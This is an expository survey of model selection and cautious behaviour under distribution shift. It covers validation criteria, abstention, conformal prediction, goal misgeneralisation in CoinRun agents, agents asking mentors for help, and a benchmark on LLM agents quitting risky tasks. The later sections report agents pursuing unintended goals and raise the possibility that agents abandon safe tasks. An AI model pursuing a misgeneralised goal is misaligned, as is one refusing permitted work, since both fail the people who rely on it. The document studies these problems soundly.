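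Holding out a domain from training seems more realistic because it tests each setting on a domain the model has not seen. However, it tests only the differences between domains the developer already has, and each trial model trains on fewer domains than the final one.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no criterion based on training domains alone can always find the best model. As with accuracy estimates, the same training data can fit labelling rules that favour different models in the new domain. Selection can still work well if the possible shifts are limited, but that is an assumption about the new domain.

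### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test platform to measure how much the criterion matters. They compared 14 training methods on seven image datasets, with 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times. The table gives accuracy for ERM and CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across domains. It also gives accuracy for ERM and IRM on ColoredMNIST, the digits with a spurious colour cue.

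| Selection data | ERM, all seven | CORAL, all seven | ERM, ColoredMNIST | IRM, ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 66.6% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Left-out domain | 63.2% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.7% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

On ColoredMNIST, IRM beats ERM by half a point with training-domain validation and by almost ten points with the oracle. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain could therefore report a large advantage that a developer could not reproduce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

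They also write that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any criterion. In their table, this holds for training-domain validation and the oracle, but CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points with left-out domains. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, about twice the largest lead of any method. The larger network also helps explain why their ERM matched earlier published results, some of which came from smaller networks.

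Validating on the training domains selected better ERM models than validating on left-out domains, by 3.4 points on average. ColoredMNIST accounts for more than 60% of that difference, and without it the gap is about 1.5 points. Left-out domains are also awkward to use with ColoredMNIST because it has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves one for training. IRM works by comparing domains, so we cannot tell from these trial runs how its penalty would behave with two training domains.

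### Left-out domains since DomainBed

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a better scoring rule could make left-out domains more useful for choosing a model. For each of eight tasks, he trained models with 64 hyperparameter settings and measured their accuracy on the target domain. He then calculated each selection method's regret, which is how far the accuracy of its chosen model fell below the best of the 64. Regret averaged 0.94 points for training-domain validation and 2.06 points for choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on left-out domains.

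Subtracting the standard deviation across left-out domains from the average reduced regret to 1.16. This favours settings that do about equally well in every domain. For example, left-out accuracies of 80%, 80% and 50% have a higher average than 68%, 66% and 64%, but a lower score (55.9 against 64.4).

Ranking most settings correctly did not guarantee a good choice. On one of the two datasets, average left-out accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.98 with target accuracy, compared with 0.94 for training-domain validation. On the other, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.81, respectively. A correlation can be high mainly because a method separates bad settings from good ones, but a developer only needs to know which of the few best settings to use.

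Zaveri then combined the two approaches in a rule that keeps the 16 settings with the highest training-domain accuracy and picks the one with the best left-out score (average minus standard deviation). He fixed this rule before testing it on two new datasets with 14 target domains. Compared with training-domain validation alone, it improved accuracy by 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with changes ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3.

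The result is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The experiments were also small, with each fit training a pretrained ResNet-18 for only 200 steps. Repeating the final training with different random seeds often changed which of the two selected settings was better. Left-out validation also takes more compute, because every candidate needs a separate training run for each omitted domain. A developer would therefore want clearer evidence of a benefit before using it.

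*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of training runs to compare ways of deciding which checkpoint, or saved version of a network, to keep. It tested compositional generalisation, which means recognising new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas. Validation on familiar combinations usually selected better checkpoints than validation on a combination left out of training. The selected checkpoints fell short of the oracle by an average of 9.26 points with familiar combinations and 9.97 points with a left-out combination.

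The difference between the two criteria is small, and the researchers left out only one combination for validation, which may be a poor guide to the others. Both criteria performed much worse than the oracle.

### How much could better selection gain?

A gap of nine points suggests that many training runs contain a much better model than the one a developer would pick. But Camposampiero and colleagues' oracle took the highest test accuracy at any point in training, which exaggerates what any real criterion could achieve. If 50 equally good checkpoints had test scores that varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about 2.2 points above the average. DomainBed limits this effect by restricting the oracle to the last checkpoint for each hyperparameter setting.

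*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also compared selected checkpoints with the best ones in the same runs (the oracle choice). In its most complex training set-ups, checkpoints selected by training-domain validation achieved about 53% of the oracle's improvement over ERM in one test setting and 26% in another. For one network, the choice of checkpoint determined whether the training method appeared to help. That network scored 1.03 points below ERM when selected on training domains, but 2.80 points above it with the oracle.

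Oracle results remain common in research. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selected its models on the test domain. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, reports oracle results alongside its main ones but warns that they are not a valid way to compare methods. A developer comparing published results should check how the researchers selected each model, because a method tuned on the test domain has an unfair advantage over one that was not.

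### Breaking near-ties

Several candidates often have almost the same validation accuracy, so the developer can choose among them by another criterion while losing little accuracy. Liu and colleagues kept every checkpoint within half a percentage point of a run's best validation accuracy. Among these, they picked the one whose probabilities best fitted the validation data, measured by a combination of log loss and calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy).

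In 360 training runs on two datasets, this method improved the average quality of the probabilities in new domains. It had no clear effect on average accuracy, which rose by 0.21 points (interval −0.06 to +0.50). However, 14% of all 540 runs, including those used to develop the method, lost at least one point of accuracy. Better probabilities are most valuable when a system uses confidence to decide whether to abstain.

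The accuracy limit is essential. When Liu and colleagues selected on calibration error alone, they picked the network from before training in about 95% of runs on one dataset, and its accuracy was only about 2%. A network that guesses among many classes with very low confidence can be well calibrated but useless.

### Worst case, regret and expected accuracy

A developer who knew exactly how each model would perform in each setting would still need a rule for choosing between them. The ERM and IRM models from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* illustrate this. The spurious cue is an actor's name, since Morgan Freeman's name usually appears in positive film reviews in the training data and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The paper tests the models on unaltered reviews ("clean"), reviews where the name agrees with the label ("correlated") and reviews where the name conflicts with it ("anti-correlated").

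The table adds each model's regret relative to the better of the two.

| Test | ERM accuracy | IRM accuracy | ERM regret | IRM regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 71.6% | 0 | 4.3 |
| Correlated | 87.0% | 72.6% | 0 | 14.4 |
| Anti-correlated | 57.4% | 67.1% | 9.7 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks the most robust model over the three tests. ERM's lowest accuracy is 57.4% and IRM's is 67.1%, so this rule picks IRM. The minimax-regret rule picks the model whose largest regret is smallest. If *A_Q*(*f*) is the accuracy of model *f* in setting *Q*, it solves

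$$\min_f\ \max_Q\ \Bigl[\max_{f'}A_Q(f')-A_Q(f)\Bigr].$$

This rule picks ERM, because ERM's largest regret is 9.7 points and IRM's is 14.4. The two rules pick different models because the worst-case rule doesn't count how much accuracy IRM loses when the name is helpful.

The expected-accuracy rule requires a forecast of how often each setting will occur. If a fraction *q* of cases is anti-correlated and the rest are correlated, ERM's expected accuracy is 87.0 − 29.6*q* and IRM's is 72.6 − 5.5*q*. ERM is therefore the better choice until *q* reaches 14.4/24.1, or about 60%. If the other cases are clean instead of correlated, the threshold falls to about 31%. Only 5% of the training reviews contained one of the inserted names. If that share stayed the same in use and every other review was clean, ERM would have the higher expected accuracy even if all the reviews with names were anti-correlated.

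The choice also depends on which settings the developer considers possible. If the name will never be helpful, only the clean and anti-correlated tests matter. IRM's largest regret is then 4.3 points, compared with 9.7 for ERM, so the regret rule picks IRM as well. If the name will never be misleading, all three rules pick ERM.

Adding a candidate can also change which of the existing models the regret rule prefers. Imagine a third model that is 70% accurate on clean reviews, 60% on correlated ones and 76% on anti-correlated ones. ERM's regret on the anti-correlated test rises to 18.6 points, while IRM's largest regret is still 14.4 and the third model's regret on the correlated test is 27. The rule now picks IRM instead of ERM. A developer who uses this rule should therefore include only models they would seriously consider using.

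The worst-case rule makes sense when a failure in any one setting would be unacceptable, and expected accuracy makes sense when the developer can forecast the settings reasonably well. Minimax regret needs no forecast and limits how much worse the chosen model could do than the best alternative. All three rules can weight errors by the harm they cause instead of using accuracy, which matters when a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

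The usual validation data would not have shown the conflict, which the researchers saw because they had built a test for it. On held-out data like the training data, ERM was 75.5% accurate and IRM 73.3%, so training-domain validation would have selected ERM. Both training domains contained names that usually agreed with the label, so validating on a left-out training domain would probably also have favored a model that relied on the names.

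The figures come from a small experiment with three random seeds. Both models used the same frozen language model, DistilBERT, and differed only in their final linear layer. The researchers also chose their standard IRM penalty by its accuracy on shifted data in related experiments, which a developer without such data could not do. The example is therefore better for explaining the rules than for deciding between ERM and IRM.

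### The Pareto frontier

Before applying any rule, a developer can discard every model that another candidate dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, where switching from one model to another means doing worse on at least one measure.

The film-review experiment included five strengths of the IRM penalty. The table gives each model's accuracy on the combined tests and how many points of accuracy it lost when a misleading name appeared.

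| Model | Accuracy | Average loss | Loss, negative reviews | Loss, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, penalty 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, penalty 25 | 74.0% | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRM, penalty 50 | 73.2% | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, penalty 75 | 72.6% | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, penalty 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

When the models are compared on accuracy and average loss, all five IRM models are on the frontier. ERM is not, because the IRM models with penalties of 10 and 25 are better on both measures. The differences in accuracy are within the variation between random seeds, but the reductions in loss are much larger than that. A developer could therefore reduce the model's reliance on names considerably with almost no drop in accuracy.

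Which models are on the frontier depends on how the developer measures robustness. With a penalty of 100, a misleading name lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raises it on positive reviews by 5.1, and these effects partly cancel in the average. If the developer instead averages the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, sensitivity is about 10 points for a penalty of 100, 6 for 75 and 8 for 50. The model with a penalty of 100 is then no longer on the frontier, because the models with penalties of 75 and 50 are both more accurate and less sensitive. The earlier comparison with ERM used the IRM model with a penalty of 100, so a developer should test the intermediate penalties before choosing between those two models.

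Adding a new candidate model can also remove an apparent trade-off. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) splits each image into pieces and uses a vision-language model to rank the pieces by relevance to the task. During training, it replaces the less relevant pieces with pieces from other images and keeps the original label. The paper also combines this method with others, including DFR, which refits a classifier on balanced data. The table gives accuracy averaged over four datasets.

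| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Rank2Replace | 80.4% | 65.3% |
| With group DRO | 81.4% | 68.0% |
| With DFR | 78.4% | 69.6% |
| With IRM | 82.0% | 72.7% |

The combination with IRM, in the last row, beats both group DRO and DFR on average and worst-group performance. Without it, a developer would have to choose between group DRO's better average and DFR's better worst-group performance. These results are averages over datasets, so a different combination could be best for a particular task.

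### Selecting on the worst group

A developer who is concerned about a known spurious feature can divide the validation data into groups like those group DRO uses in training, and select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group. For the skin-lesion classifiers, this can reveal the failure on unmarked cancers even if those cancers are too rare to affect average accuracy.

The method needs group labels for the validation data, even if training does not use them, and enough examples in each group. With only 56 unmarked cancers, a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points. If the developer compares many models on those 56 images, the best model's score will probably be too high, so the developer should check it on fresh examples. If the validation data contain no unmarked cancers, the method cannot detect the problem.

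A vision-language model may be able to supply missing labels for the environment, such as the background of a picture. Feng and colleagues tried this with five training methods that use such labels. The best worst-group accuracy was 62.5% with the true labels and 61.3% with labels from vision-language models. Random errors were more harmful. When half the labels were noisy, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.6 to 18.6 points, depending on the method, while average accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

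These experiments used the labels for training, so they provide only indirect evidence about using labels to select models. They suggest that automatic labels can be good enough when the relevant attribute is visible and someone knows to ask about it. A hidden difference between hospitals would be much harder to label this way.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Instead of choosing between an accurate model and a robust one, a developer can sometimes average their weights. If the models have the same architecture and weights θ₁ and θ₂, the combined model has the weights

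$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1+\alpha\,\theta_2,$$

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original.

The infection example shows why averaging models can work. The most predictive model gives the laboratory reading a weight of 0.5 and the most cautious one ignores it, so their average gives it a weight of 0.25. When the squared offset in the equipment is 2, the averaged model has a lower error than either original. Across squared offsets of 0, 2 and 10, its largest regret is 0.25, compared with 2.0 for the most predictive model and 0.5 for the cautious one. The cautious model still has a lower error than the averaged model when the squared offset is 10.

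Averaging the weights of two linear regression models gives a model whose squared error is at most the average of their squared errors. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. For example, a network can compute *x* as ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*). Its two units have input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units reverses the order of both pairs of weights but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the two versions sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

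Averaging weights is therefore more promising for models that share a starting point, such as a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned from it, or checkpoints from one training run. Liu and colleagues describe two methods that average checkpoints within a run. SWAD averages the weights from many points along one run. Ensemble of Averages uses a moving average of the weights within each run, then combines the predictions of several independent runs. Combining predictions avoids mismatched units, but the system must run every network on each input.

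Both methods aim to improve generalisation to new domains, and neither specifically combines an accurate model with a robust one. Evidence that they work is therefore only indirect evidence for averaging a pair like ERM and IRM. Such averaging would be easy to test on the film-review models. They share frozen features and have linear final layers, so averaging their weights is exactly the same as averaging their logits, and mismatched units cannot arise.

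The developer must also choose α, and this choice again depends on the validation data, because held-out training data will tend to favour the more predictive model, while data from a misleading group will favour the more robust one. The developer can sensibly treat a few averaged models as extra candidates and compare them with the originals on every shift for which labelled examples are available.

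## What should a system do once extrapolation is flagged?

Once a detector flags an input, the system can abstain, widen its stated uncertainty, switch to a more robust model or refer the input to a person. The best response depends on how much harm errors and delays would cause, and on whether the alternative is any better on the flagged inputs.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

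$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4$$

points, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. More generally, if a correct answer earns *c*, a wrong one loses *w* and abstaining earns *a*, the system should answer when

$$p>\frac{w+a}{w+c}.$$

If each abstention uses specialist time worth half a point, *a* is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 70%. If abstaining loses no points but a wrong answer loses 99, the threshold rises to 99%.

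The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, which a model's confidence can overstate. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 90%, each of those answers loses 1 point on average, even though applying the rule to the model's confidence would favor giving them.

A detector's flag does not show that *p* is low either. In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs, only 16% of the flagged inputs were OOD. Suppose the model gets all of those wrong, because they belong to new classes, and gets 95% of the false alarms right. It is then right on about 80% of flagged inputs, so abstaining on every flag would gain almost nothing with these rewards. A developer who can label some flagged cases should therefore measure the model's accuracy on them before deciding what a flag should trigger.

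*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the two measures that researchers use for models that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective error rate of 5%. A developer can cap error and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise error.

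One benchmark compared 18 methods for deciding when a classifier should abstain, using 44 image and tabular datasets. Some methods add an "abstain" class to the network, some train a separate output that decides which cases to accept, and others set a threshold on a trained classifier's confidence. No method was clearly best, and most differences were not statistically significant, so a simple confidence threshold is a reasonable place to start.

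To get 80% coverage, the developer sets that threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on held-out data. If half the cases in a new domain fell below it, a clinic that had planned for 200 referrals per 1,000 patients would receive 500. Pugnana and colleagues note that the referrals need not all go to people. A slower model that uses extra, more expensive measurements could handle some of them.

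### Training a network to abstain

Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the best constant prediction, and they used this drift to make a system more cautious. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, which on CIFAR-10 meant choosing one of the ten classes or abstaining. A correct class earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. The system takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

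The ten classes are equally common, so choosing one blindly earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, while abstaining earns 0. A network whose predicted rewards drift all the way to these averages will therefore abstain, but a smaller drift is enough. If the predicted reward for the right class starts at 1, it falls below zero after moving 22% of the way to −3.5.

In tests on four image datasets, this system earned about as much reward as an ordinary classifier on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, it abstained more often and its advantage grew. An "oracle", a classifier with a confidence threshold calibrated on the shifted images, still did better, but the gap was small compared with that advantage. However, the ordinary classifier had no real way to abstain, so it was fairly easy to beat. A harder test would have let it abstain whenever its confidence fell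 below 80%, without calibrating that threshold on the new images. Kang and colleagues do not claim that their method is the best available.

The method can also fail when one class is very common. If 95% of lesions in the training data are harmless, always answering "harmless" earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75 points. A network whose predicted rewards drift to these averages on unfamiliar inputs will then call every unfamiliar lesion harmless. It would abstain only if the penalty for missing a cancer were more than 19 points, so the developer has to account for class frequencies when setting the penalties. Even then, the method depends on the drift, which does not occur for every unfamiliar input.

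### Widening the stated uncertainty

A system can also give a less precise answer. Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. The developer measures the model's errors on labelled examples held out from training and sorts them by size. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the range extends on either side of a new prediction by the 90th-smallest error. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This works for any model, although a bad model has wide ranges. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the range may fail more often for some kinds of case than for others.

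A covariate shift breaks the guarantee because it changes the mix of cases. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors are spread evenly from 0 to 2 days for adults and from 0 to 10 days for children. A range of ±1.96 days around the prediction contains the true value 90% of the time in a hospital where 90% of patients are adults, but only 59% of the time in one where half are children.

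The developer can correct for this by giving more weight to examples that are more common in the new domain. Let *s_i* be the error on example *i*, and let *w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*)/*p*_old(*x*) be how many times more common an input is in the new domain than in the old one. For a new input *x* and a permitted failure rate α, the range extends by the smallest *q* for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)+w(x)}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

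In the example, each child counts as 5 patients and each adult as 0.56. With plenty of data, the range widens to about ±8 days, which contains the true value for all the adults and 80% of the children, or 90% overall.

This correction works only if the old and new data overlap. The new input's weight is in the denominator but not the numerator, because its error is unknown. If that weight is too large, no *q* satisfies the condition and the range has to include every possible value. With 99 examples whose weights add up to 99, and α at 10%, this happens when an input is more than 11 times as common in the new domain as in the old one. If the old hospital never treated infants, the ratio for an infant is infinite, so the data support no finite range and the system in effect abstains.

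Developers have to estimate these ratios, often with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. Such a classifier may give a large but finite ratio where the true one is infinite, which hides the lack of overlap. Reweighting also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels has stayed the same, so it cannot help if unmarked lesions were nearly all harmless in the archive but include ordinary cancers in a new clinic.

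*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal thresholds to a robot that reads industrial gauges. One network was trained to predict the next frame in videos of successful readings, and another to do the same for known failures, such as a blocked view. A video counts as OOD if both networks predict it badly. The system distinguished successes, known failures and OOD cases with over 90% accuracy, and earlier than a human observer. Separating known failures from OOD cases lets a robot respond differently to a blocked view and to glare.

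The researchers do not assume that the conformal guarantee holds for their robot. They warn that changes in the environment, operator or hardware can make old thresholds wrong until someone recalibrates them. Their videos came from two sites over about a month, so the tests probably included few such changes.

### Switching to a more robust model

Switching models lets the system keep answering. Suppose a detector for the two invented skin-lesion classifiers flags 80% of photographs without ink and 5% of archive photographs. The system uses the ink classifier by default and the other classifier for flagged photographs. If each classifier's error rate is the same on flagged and unflagged photographs, the system's error rate is 5.2% on the archive and 14.8% on photographs without ink, compared with 5% and 30% for the ink classifier alone.

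These gains depend on detecting the right change. A detector that checks single images for novelty would probably miss unmarked lesions, although one that compares whole batches might detect that none of a clinic's photographs contain ink. If photographs without ink are also poorly lit, the ink classifier has the lower error (35% against 40%), so switching away from it makes the system worse.

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of predicting a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its load, the weather and similar measurements. Bad predictions can be dangerous, because a ship that carries too little fuel could run out at sea. The paper compares neural networks with a symbolic model, which uses explicit formulas, from the shipping software company DeepSea.

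The test data included real measurements and simulated ones, for which a physics model supplied the correct power. One simulated set covers all combinations of conditions equally, including rare ones such as high speed in severe weather. Because captains seldom sail fast in such weather, a network could learn a misleading relation between weather and speed that ordinary test data would never reveal.

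The table gives results for ensembles of each model. The first three columns are typical errors in kilowatts (root mean squared error). The last two combine error with uncertainty. Lower is better in every column.

| Ensemble | Simulated, familiar | Simulated, all combinations | Real, shifted | Retention score, all combinations | Retention score, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 1,076 | 1,427 | 1,928 | 4.20 | 9.52 |
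| Monte Carlo dropout | 1,069 | 1,498 | 1,925 | 4.97 | 9.28 |
| Variational networks | 1,069 | 1,446 | 1,895 | 4.32 | 9.13 |
| Symbolic model | 1,117 | 1,204 | 2,341 | 4.41 | 13.56 |

The retention score measures how quickly the average error falls as true answers replace the model's predictions, starting with the most uncertain. Suppose four predictions have squared errors of 9, 4, 1 and 0. If the first is the most uncertain, replacing it lowers the average from 3.5 to 1.25. If the last is the most uncertain, replacing it leaves the average at 3.5.

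On the simulated set with all combinations, the symbolic model had by far the lowest error. When uncertainty was also taken into account, the ordinary and variational networks did slightly better than the symbolic model, while Monte Carlo dropout still did worse. A less robust model can therefore be the better choice if its uncertainty shows which predictions to replace and someone is available to replace them.

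The symbolic model was steadier only in the simulation. It had the highest error on real data from shifted conditions, so a system that switched to it after every warning would have done worse there. Its formulas may resemble those of the simulator, which would explain the difference, but the model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check. The retention score is optimistic because it assumes that a perfect answer replaces each uncertain prediction. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how a route planner or a clinician would use the uncertainty.

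### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent takes many actions in a row, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies failures that produce no error message and divides them into omissions and harmful actions. After an omission, the agent has stopped but the goal is still achievable, whereas a harmful action puts the goal out of reach. Stopping is therefore usually the safer response to a warning, but the timing matters. For example, an agent that stops after deleting a database and before restoring the backup leaves the database missing.

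In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this as an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem more generally. If two substantially different goals fit the training environment, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere.

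More varied training can prevent this failure. In the 2021 experiments, agents were less likely to ignore the coin if it was placed randomly in more of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that even modest variety was enough, since agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find it anywhere. But designers can add this variety only if they foresee what will change.

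### Asking for help

An agent that recognises its own uncertainty could ask for help instead. *YRC-Bench* (2025) studies when a novice agent should hand control to an expert. The developer has to design the rule for asking before the expert or the new environment is available, using only the novice and its training environment. This makes the rule hard to validate, for much the same reason that a robust model is hard to select.

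*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested several rules for when a novice agent should ask an expert for help in CoinRun. The expert was an agent trained with randomly placed coins. Rules based on the novice's uncertainty about its next action always made it perform better than it did alone, even when it rarely asked. But the novice tended to ask only after it had gone wrong, which would be too late if the mistake were irreversible.

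Plaut describes a larger set of tests by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. They compared each rule with deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Neither an ensemble nor SVDD, a standard detector that draws a boundary around familiar inputs, beat this baseline. Plaut suggests that these methods fail because only the position of a small yellow object changes, a subtler shift than detectors usually face. The ensemble members may also all have learned to run right, and so rarely disagree.

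The two best rules were simple. One asks when the agent's most probable action falls below a probability threshold. The other asks with a small fixed probability *q* at every step, so the chance of having asked by step *t* is

$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

If *q* is 0.5%, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 22% chance of asking for help, but one still running against the wall after 500 steps has a 92% chance. Stuck agents are therefore more likely to get help. As Plaut points out, the rule works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often arrive too late. He describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

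### Learning several candidate goals

A system can also ask what its goal is, instead of asking for help with individual actions. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested concept extrapolation in *CoinRun*. This method looks for several goals that fit the training rewards. Like DivDis, which trains several classifiers to make unrelated predictions, it uses unlabelled data from the new setting to separate the candidates.

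The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right for 50 steps in each and receiving no rewards. The software used images from these levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could look at one typical picture for each and choose the intended goal, providing a single bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

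| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did little better than one that always moved right, so it was probably collecting most of its coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues saw the improved agent turn back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that its goal had changed. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It also had extra practice on the new levels, which may account for some of the gain. The software is proprietary, and its developers ran the test themselves.

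The agent that pursued both goals maximised the average of the two rewards. This works in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then run to the end. It works less well when the candidate goals conflict. If a coffee robot's three candidate goals give rewards of +1, −1 and 0 for breaking a vase, the average is 0 and the robot has no reason to avoid breaking it. Judging each action by the lowest reward any candidate goal gives it would protect the vase, but with enough candidates, almost any action looks bad under one of them. Asking a person is then more useful than any way of combining the candidate goals.

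### Guarantees for cautious agents

Learning algorithms with proven guarantees usually try everything, which is unacceptable if some errors are permanent. Suppose an agent faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0 forever. The agent can't find out which is which on its own without risking the permanent loss of reward, so it needs outside information, which a mentor can provide.

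In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) analyse an agent that mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks can both approach zero over time. For example, if the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask on 1% of its first 10,000 steps but 0.1% of its first million.

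The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The second assumption is unrealistic, as Plaut acknowledges. In the CoinRun experiments, for example, moving the coin barely changes the image, so a pixel-based measure would treat the old and new levels as nearly identical.

When no mentor is available, an agent can take a safe action instead. Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that receives a reward of 0 for abstaining and an unknown, possibly very negative, reward for acting. When it abstains, it does not learn what reward it would have received for acting. They assume that acting is beneficial in fully familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose the reward for acting is 1 in the most familiar situation and changes by at most 2 per unit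 of distance from that situation. At a distance of 0.4, the reward must be at least 0.2, but at a distance of 3 it could be as low as −5.

The algorithm explores a region around the familiar situations, stops acting wherever the results are bad, and always abstains outside that region. Over time, its average reward approaches the best possible. The proof also requires situations to be drawn independently from one distribution, an assumption that fits a changing world poorly.

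### Caution in language models

Most language model developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot measure how far a question is from it. Plaut therefore uses uncertainty as a proxy for unfamiliarity. In 2025, he and two colleagues tested whether the probabilities that 15 language models assigned to multiple-choice answers could serve as that proxy.

In models fine-tuned for chat, the probabilities did not match how often the answers were right, and more capable models were no better. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this relation was stronger in more capable models. Suppose a model gives a probability of 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. A threshold of 80% would accept every answer, while a threshold of 90% would accept only the right ones. A developer can therefore use the probabilities to decide which answers to accept,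 but needs labelled questions to find the right threshold. That threshold may not work for other kinds of question.

Multiple-choice questions are far simpler than the tasks language models carry out as agents with access to email, files or bank accounts. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents would stop when a task became risky. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

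| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The listed situations included being unable to rule out harmful consequences and needing more information to act safely. Safety scores rose most for the models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, by an average of 0.64 points, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

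The result is encouraging because anyone can add such an instruction. However, the longer instruction also tells the agent to be careful, and the experiment included no instruction that urged care without mentioning quitting, so the gain may not come from quitting itself. The averages also do not show how often agents abandoned safe tasks, and all the results come from one benchmark.

### The case for caution

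Plaut argues, by ruling out the alternatives, that an agent should recognise uncertain situations, ask for help and do something safe while it waits. Training cannot cover every situation, and some situations, such as the vase, have no answer in the training data. People cannot check every action of a large number of agents, and they may react too slowly. A second AI system could do the checking, but it might misgeneralise too.

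One objection is that even occasional requests for help can require too many people. If 1,000 agents each make 500 decisions a day and ask for help with 1% of them, they send 5,000 questions a day. If each person can answer 200, that takes 25 people, and many of the questions may be false alarms. Plaut replies that nobody should use agents for high-stakes work if people cannot supervise them at least partly. He expects commercial pressure to lead companies to use them without that supervision anyway, so he also studies agents that act cautiously without help.

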